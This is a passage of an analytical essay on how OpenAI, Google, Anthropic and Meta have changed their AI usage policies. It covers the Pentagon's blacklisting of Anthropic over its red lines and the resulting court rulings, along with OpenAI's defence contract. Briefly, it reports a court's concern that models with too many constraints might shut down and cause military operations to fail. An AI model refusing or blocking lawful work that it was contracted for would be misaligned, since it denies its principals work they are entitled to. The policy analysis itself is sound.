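Companies enforce their policies mainly by monitoring accounts. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists and software that recognises known files to scan what users write and do. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, and OpenAI can withdraw a user's access. In August 2026 it banned a group of Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed expert community in Israel, according to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of misattributed academic work and an index that ranked countries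 by "sovereignty" and favoured Russia.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). That total includes accounts that broke its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, so it does not show how many accounts Anthropic banned for using Claude for surveillance.

Models and filters can also refuse a request before any harm occurs, whereas a ban usually comes afterwards. But a filter processes only the request, not the purpose behind it, so it can detect a request for malware more easily than it can distinguish a shop's customer addresses from the addresses of people who attended a protest. Anthropic now states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

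Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for punishing users. Its 2024 policy let it act "if we learn that you have violated" the rules, but the current one lets it act "if we suspect that you may have". Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the company also added two milder responses, warning a user and limiting access. The 2023 policy had already included warnings, but the 2024 version dropped them.

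### The changes side by side

The table compares successive versions of each company's rules. "Wider ban" means that the company extended an existing ban to more conduct or more people.

| Company and date in force | Subject | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Military use | Banned as "military and warfare" | Not named, though weapons and harm to others are | Deleted ban |
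| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weapons | No developing or using them | No procuring them either | Wider ban |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Police work | Not named among uses needing approval | Banned without OpenAI's approval | New ban |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Automation without human review | No high-stakes decisions | No high-stakes transactions, submissions or other actions either | Wider ban |
| Google, February 2025 | Weapons and surveillance | A list of applications Google would not pursue | No list | Deleted ban |
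| Anthropic, June 2024 | Politics | Businesses could not campaign or lobby | No user could promote a candidate, party or position | Wider ban |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Governments | No exception | Contracts may adjust the rules for some agencies | New exception |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Politics | Campaigning and lobbying banned | Only deception, disruption and voter targeting banned | Narrower ban |
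| Anthropic, September 2025 | Police work | Banned except for listed uses | Allowed except for listed uses | Clearer wording, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Hacking | Short general bans | A detailed section | Wider ban |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Weapons | No making or designing them | No software for targeting, fire control or engagement either | Wider ban |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Voter targeting | Banned | Not named | Deleted ban |
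| Anthropic, November 2026 | Networks of fake websites | Banned by several scattered rules | Banned in one section | Clearer wording |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Cruelty towards its models | No rule | Banned if sustained and needless | New ban |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Cyber and life-science work | No verification programme named | Vetted users may apply for adjusted safeguards | New exception |

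Seven of these changes tighten the rules and six loosen them, but as with the wiretap list, the count is a poor guide to their effect. OpenAI removed the clearest obstacle to a class of customers by deleting three words, whereas few people will break the rule on cruelty to a chatbot.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first rules worked more like a permission system. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets. By November 2021 it listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it did not allow, and it reviewed developers' applications. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval, and the next month it stopped requiring them to register and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT. This change from checking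 uses beforehand to looking for violations afterwards probably allowed more uses than any later edit to a single clause.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced.

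OpenAI gave two reasons for the deletion. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains the deletion better, since the old ban would on its face have ruled out even defensive work for a military customer. A simpler policy could still have included the three deleted words.

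Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Khlaaf warned that inaccurate and biased language models would make military operations less precise and harm more civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, argued that the move from "warfare" to "weapons" let a company support an army's command systems as long as it avoided weapons in a narrow sense. Suchman's reading fits the text well, since the old ban covered war as a whole and most of what an army does with software involves no weapon directly. But the old ban may have meant little in practice. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

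In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with a single policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) extended the weapons ban to procurement and mentioned conventional weapons. Most public attention went to a different rule, which barred tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Rules*, the company replied that ChatGPT would still offer general information on health, law and finance.

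The 2025 text also required OpenAI's approval for national-security and intelligence uses, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Since 20 November 2026 law enforcement has needed approval too. Companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models must now also get approval, but apps that only use a model for their own features do not need it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). OpenAI has therefore gone back to checking uses in advance for these groups.

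### Google

Google's best-known list applied to its own work. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, chief executive Sundar Pichai published AI principles that named four kinds of application the company would not pursue. These were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

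Google's promise was narrower than many people remembered. It ruled out AI for weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, but Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post that day, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They also argued that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This partly keeps the fourth commitment, but as a standard to aim for. The old list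 had named specific things that employees and outsiders could object to.

Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch argued that the episode showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The deletion freed Google to sell things it had promised not to build, but it did not allow Google's customers to do anything new, because they are subject to a separate policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI.

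### Anthropic on weapons and surveillance

Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy since September 2023. Its rules on weapons have become much more detailed, though not steadily stricter. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade customers to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons. The *Usage Policy* (2024) added producing and modifying them but left out "utilize", so for a time the main weapons clause did not mention using weapons, although other rules banned violence.

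ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes the September 2025 version, which added biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. The current text drops "high-yield", so it covers smaller bombs too. It also bans developing or operating software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and fitting weapons to drones. The word "operate" closes the gap left when "utilize" was removed. Anthropic said it had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Verge.

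Anthropic already banned battlefield management software, which helps commanders follow and direct a fight, in 2023 as a form of covert tracking. Its policy still lists this software as an example under the ban on tracking people without their consent. A supply officer planning fuel deliveries could argue that the ban does not apply, because nobody is tracking a person.

The rules for police have been both tightened and loosened. In 2023 Anthropic banned all law-enforcement uses except back-office work and data analysis for purposes such as finding missing persons, and it limited those exceptions to American agencies. In 2024 it extended them to agencies in any country. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says that the exceptions had made it hard to tell what the company permitted, and that the new wording "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

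That is hard to accept in full, because the form of the rule changed. Under the 2024 text, a detective could not use Claude to help draft questions for a witness, because this was a law-enforcement application other than back-office work or a search for a missing person. The current text bans specific police uses, and none of them obviously covers this task.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a Semafor report that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and that the limits had angered the Trump administration.

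In 2026 Anthropic tightened those limits. The 2024 ban on criminal-justice decisions gave parole and sentencing as examples, and the current ban also covers suggesting whom to investigate, charge or arrest. The ban on tracking now extends to a person's property and to "analysis of previously collected data", which would bar an officer from using Claude to follow one driver through a month of stored licence-plate records. Customers also may not use Claude to improve surveillance tools built for a banned purpose.

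Other bans in the same section have become narrower since 2024. Anthropic used to forbid scoring people by their trustworthiness or social behaviour, but now forbids it only "without notification or their consent", which could mean that telling people is enough. The ban on systems that infer emotions now has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

### Anthropic on politics and other uses

Until September 2025, Anthropic banned the use of its models for nearly all political campaigning and lobbying. The company said it had done so because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy. Users complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic therefore limited it to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns, and said the narrower ban would still prohibit activity that was "misleading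 or invasive".

Fourteen months later it also dropped the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". According to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), the company wanted to allow legitimate civic projects, such as translating instructions for voters. But it could have done that with a short exception. Deleting the rule seems to also let campaigns write a different message for each voter from their personal data, provided the messages are honest and the campaign obeys privacy law.

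Anthropic's revision dropped its blanket ban on targeting by political campaigns but spelled out its bans on fake personas and hidden sponsorship. Rijo reported the first change, while Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described a tightening of the election rules ahead of the American midterms. However, the new text took effect nine days after the midterms. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying altogether, so it is now stricter than Anthropic on politics, while Anthropic's published rules are stricter on weapons.

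Anthropic has also adjusted its rules for sensitive decisions. In 2023 it banned businesses from automating decisions about loans, jobs and housing. Since 2024 it has allowed customers to use Claude for such decisions if a qualified person reviews the output and the people affected know that AI was involved. In 2025 the company limited these conditions to outputs that reach consumers. The 2026 version lists 11 areas in detail and adds safety rules for machines that Claude controls, but it drops automatically published news from the list. It no longer requires human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim.

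Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models attracted the most headlines. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to extreme cases with "no discernible purpose", and the main penalty is that the conversation ends. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the idea that a chatbot needs protection.

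### Exceptions for vetted users

Some work looks the same whether a defender or an attacker does it. For example, security testers and intruders both look for holes in a company's network, but only the testers have its permission. Anthropic's policy allows the testers' work, but its filters may block it because they cannot check for that permission. The current policy therefore lets users apply to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Accepted users get what Anthropic calls "adjusted safeguards".

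These programmes widen access without adding a permitted purpose to the public text. Accepted testers still may not break into a system without its owner's authorisation, but the filters block their work less often. The alternative, loosening the filters for everyone, would also help intruders. The programmes' weakness is that they depend heavily on vetting. The policy mentions "program-specific eligibility criteria" without setting them out, and a user who passes the check could later do something the filters would have stopped.

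OpenAI runs similar schemes. Its cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, includes "Trusted Access for Cyber" agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, several European countries and EU institutions. OpenAI also gives selected American and allied government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for public-health and biodefence work.

OpenAI's policy goes further than adjusting filters by letting the company excuse chosen partners from "certain restrictions" in the policy itself. OpenAI decides case by case, after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This is more orderly than GEDmatch's exception for the Utah assault because OpenAI has announced in advance that it makes exceptions and what it considers. As with GEDmatch, though, users have no say.

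### How outsiders learn of a change

Companies now usually publish a new policy about a month before it takes effect. Anthropic gave 31 days' notice in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and it offers to email customers when the policy changes. OpenAI gave 30 days in 2026. The software company Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October, so that text was public at least 26 days before it took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both link to the previous version. Google put a note at the top of Pichai's 2018 post saying that the principles had changed, but reporters, not the company, pointed out what it had removed.

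Companies write the summaries of their own policy changes, and notice does not help much if the summary leaves out an important change. OpenAI's changelog for 10 January 2024 records only that the company made its policies "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance". In an August 2025 post, Anthropic explained its changes on hacking, politics, police and high-risk uses but did not mention that it had rewritten the weapons clause. The Verge found the rewritten clause by comparing the two texts, and reported it in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*.

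Companies also often call policy changes clarifications. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of that year's edits as clarifying existing rules. This is accurate for the new section on fake accounts and websites, which Anthropic's earlier rules already banned in several places, but not for the removal of the ban on voter targeting. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also describes its rules on high-stakes uses as clarified, although they now cover actions as well as decisions.

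ConductAtlas, an automated tracker, provides another check by monitoring 343 platforms for changes, daily where it can, and storing each version it captures. It has captured five versions of Anthropic's policy. Its *Policy Drift Analysis* counts three significant changes across all of Anthropic's documents since March 2026, one of them bad for consumers.

The site's stored copies are more useful than its commentary, which a language model writes and, according to the site, no person reads. ConductAtlas describes the 2026 policy as now explicitly prohibiting weapons development, though Anthropic had banned it in some form since 2023. Its summary of the new enforcement clause lists the extra penalties but omits that the trigger changed from learning of a violation to suspecting one. The site has also withdrawn some of the policy clauses it had published, and it logs these corrections publicly.

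## Military and national-security exceptions made by contract

A company can loosen its rules for one customer without changing its public usage policy. In June 2024, Anthropic added a clause to its policy that lets it do this by tailoring restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. The remaining limits and safeguards have to be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause doesn't list any agencies or uses, so it doesn't show what a particular agency may do with Claude.

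In a 2024 post, Anthropic described an early set of exceptions for American intelligence work, which let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence within the law. They could use it to fight human trafficking, for example, to detect secret influence or sabotage operations, or to spot military activity early enough that diplomats might have time to prevent it. The company kept its other restrictions, including those on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at the second level of its own risk scale.

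By January 2026 the exceptions had grown. The rules for the Pentagon's use of Claude then allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. In September 2025, Anthropic had added a detailed section banning hacking to its public policy. The two are compatible, since a military operation may have legal authority that a criminal lacks. But anyone who read only the public policy would have concluded that Anthropic was getting stricter about all hacking.

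Llama, Meta's family of models that anyone can download, has terms that ban military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but made an exception for American agencies working on defence and national security, and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, news outlets had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama despite the ban. Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. In practice the ban restrained companies that take licences seriously, and the exception freed the American ones. Meta later extended the exception to several allied countries.

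### From two red lines to a blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn it began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which became known as its red lines.

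Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the department's position a general rule. In a memo on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A contract with that term has no permitted-use list of its own. It allows any use the law allows, so its scope changes when the law does.

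Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, the department might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

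Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new draft wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

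Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March. Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic filed that case there. A district court in San Francisco heard the rest.

### Two courts and two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin found no evidence of such a risk. Once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed into it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department's remaining argument was that it could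 not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the First Amendment, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond.

Lin also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to make every military contractor stop doing business with Anthropic. The government weakened its own case because, while its lawyers defended the label, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun using it. But Lin's order leaves the department free to choose its AI supplier, so a company has no right to a contract containing its red lines, though it has some protection against punishment for insisting on them.

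The appeals court had already declined to suspend the other designation in April. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an armed conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Lin had treated this opacity as a feature of all such models, but Rao seemed to see it as a reason to let the Pentagon be cautious.

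On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, accepted the government's concern that models with too many constraints might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use an old version for ever. They also rejected the free-speech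 claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the presumption that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours. In the 2018 law "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not open enforcement of a restriction that both sides knew about. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when, in his view, Congress's own words point to different threats.

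Henderson's warning seems right about the incentives. Under the majority's reading, the government has a legal ground for excluding a supplier that openly keeps a use restriction, however honest the supplier is. Few companies will risk that for a restriction they care about only moderately.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20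 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the 2018 designation stays in force. Lin's ruling has removed the other designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI announced three red lines, published the agreement's main clauses, and on 2 March added stricter wording on surveillance. The table compares the red lines in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with the contract text.

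| Subject | Red line as announced | Contract wording | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in general | None | "All lawful purposes" | Law, and "well-established" safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No directing them | No directing them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Law and policy; cloud-only deployment |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones | No taking over decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval | Law and policy |
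| Surveillance (February) | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" named laws | Law and policy |
| Surveillance (March) | The same | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Mostly the contract itself |
| Domestic law enforcement | None | None, except as the law permits | Law |

The March wording on surveillance comes closest to an outright ban. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as banning only surveillance that is already illegal. But the next sentence extends the ban to tracking people with "commercially acquired" personal information. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, so a ban that covers purchased records must go further than current law.

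The March ban still has gaps. It covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so it might not apply when a search aimed at foreigners picks up Americans' messages. It protects "U.S. persons and nationals", a phrase that would normally leave out a foreign student or a tourist.

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. A Pentagon analyst buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to identify who attended a protest outside a military base and where each of them lives. If no law forbids this, a bare "all lawful uses" term allows it. OpenAI's February wording might allow it too, because the analyst could argue that a search about one protest is not "unconstrained" and that records on open sale are not "private". The March wording forbids it, since the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Anthropic's red line is less clear, because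 it covers "mass" surveillance and a protest of 200 people may not be big enough to count. OpenAI's March text is therefore probably stricter than Anthropic's red line on small-scale tracking.

The contract's limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions depend on outside rules. The announced red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the contract does so only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The main policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In some cases that judgment could consist of a decision to launch, and the clause would then forbid less than the red line.

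OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only for the requirement to test weapons systems. The ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. Under the reference canon, a general reference like this includes later changes to the law, and a judge might read a contract similarly. Another clause may fix the date, and OpenAI's public statement would be some evidence of how it understood the contract. A sentence fixing the rules as of February 2026 would have settled the question.

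OpenAI also relies on technical control. It runs the model on cloud servers, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It has full discretion over the filters and classifiers around the model and can update them, and engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. OpenAI argues that its deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. That holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, because a model on a distant server could still choose the targets.

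Anthropic had fewer technical controls over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Lin called its restrictions "a purely contractual limit" in the order. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, had a safeguard that recorded risk scores for prompts, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. OpenAI can therefore fairly argue that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. But Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. Outsiders cannot judge how well the filters work in a classified system.

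The government's objection to Anthropic also applies to OpenAI's arrangement. Michael feared that a supplier could change a model's behaviour in the middle of an operation. According to Lin, Anthropic could not do so once it had delivered a model, whereas OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon might describe ending the contract, or a filter that blocked a lawful task, as denying a system's function. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply-chain label, and OpenAI's own contract would be safer if the courts struck the label down.

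OpenAI also said it had been assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. For now, this excludes the offices most likely to handle large amounts of personal data. But a new agreement would be another private contract, which the company would not have to publish.

### Google, xAI and the documents The Intercept obtained

Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Google dropped its public list of weapons and surveillance applications in February 2025, five months before it signed its contract. Hegseth told Amodei in February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January memo requires "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so new contracts with Google and xAI should contain it, but this is an inference from the memo, not the contracts.

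The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages about the four companies' July 2025 contracts and later amendments by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, though many of the documents were heavily redacted (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", with the stated goal to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now uses across its classified networks.

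That description of purpose sets almost no limit, because a logistics tool and a targeting tool both improve military advantage. Any limit has to come from a separate clause or from the law. All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the department share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to state the extent of the collaboration explicitly.

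The set includes one contract on OpenAI's deployment to classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other three companies. Getting even redacted versions required a lawsuit, whereas anyone can compare two versions of a public usage policy in an afternoon. OpenAI's clauses are easier to examine only because the company chose to publish them during a public dispute.

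### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the law, and military officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that only officials who answer to the president and the voters should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology is an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

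Michael gave examples of how this could go wrong. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic had offered the exception as a concession, but a commander under fire would be unlikely to see it as one. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

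The government's argument is stronger when the Pentagon buys from several companies. If four suppliers each prohibited different uses, officers would have to work out which model they may use for which task, and a supplier could change its prohibitions when its contract came up for renewal.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. His two exceptions rest on different grounds.

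Amodei argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government may legally buy a record of one person's visit to a shop, which reveals little on its own, but powerful AI can combine millions of such records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at very low cost per person.

Amodei argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, and that the guardrails for fully autonomous weapons do not exist. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracies, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the department had not accepted. This red line is provisional, since better models and testing could remove the reason for it.

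The accountability argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing to buy Claude, but not in punishing a company that declines to sell on its terms. Anthropic has shown that the law has a gap, but not that a company is the right body to fill it. Its red lines are promises it could rewrite, and by its own account it was willing to give up most of its other restrictions during the talks.

Critics of "lawful use" terms also object that what a contract permits can change while its wording stays the same. Congress can amend a statute. The president can replace Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies, and the Secretary can revise Directive 3000.09, both without a vote or the supplier's consent. Government lawyers also first decide what is lawful, and in classified programmes the public may never see their reasoning. A company that signs such a term has agreed to future rules it cannot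 yet read. Supporters can reply that every other supplier does the same, and that a truck manufacturer has no say over where the army drives its trucks. The comparison is weaker when the maker knows that its product fails in certain uses and the buyer may not.

### Putting the limits in statute

Contracts that allow all lawful uses give Congress unusual influence, because a new legal restriction would narrow all of them at once, whatever the company had negotiated. If a statute required human control over lethal force, OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons would set a firm limit, which it does not do now.

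Congress is considering limits on military AI mainly through the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, June 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges Congress to put robust safeguards into the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

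A separate bipartisan Senate bill would do less, directing the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could show lawmakers how the military uses commercial models, which they now learn mostly from lawsuits and leaks. But the voluntary guidance would not remove any use from the permitted list.

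Congress has found it hard to limit government purchases of personal data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it. The Senate never voted on the bill. A similar law would deal with Amodei's main example of legal surveillance and bind the government whichever company's model it used.

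By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and negotiators could drop or weaken Kelly's provision.

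## Why entries are easier to add than to remove

Congress has taken no crime off the wiretap list since 1968, and Britain deleted 1.8 million DNA profiles only after a court ruled against the government. Most explanations of why lists rarely shrink come from writing on government power in general, and some fit permitted-use lists better than others.

### Systems already paid for

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where one decision makes a second materially more likely, though people who supported the first may oppose the second. He wanted to replace the metaphor with the actual steps by which this happens, several of which do not require anyone to change their mind.

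In one of Volokh's hypothetical examples, voters decide whether to put video cameras on street lamps, and later whether to add face recognition and keep the recordings permanently. Any change needs 55 percent of the vote, which stands in for the hurdles a new law usually faces. The last column of the table follows from the same voter preferences.

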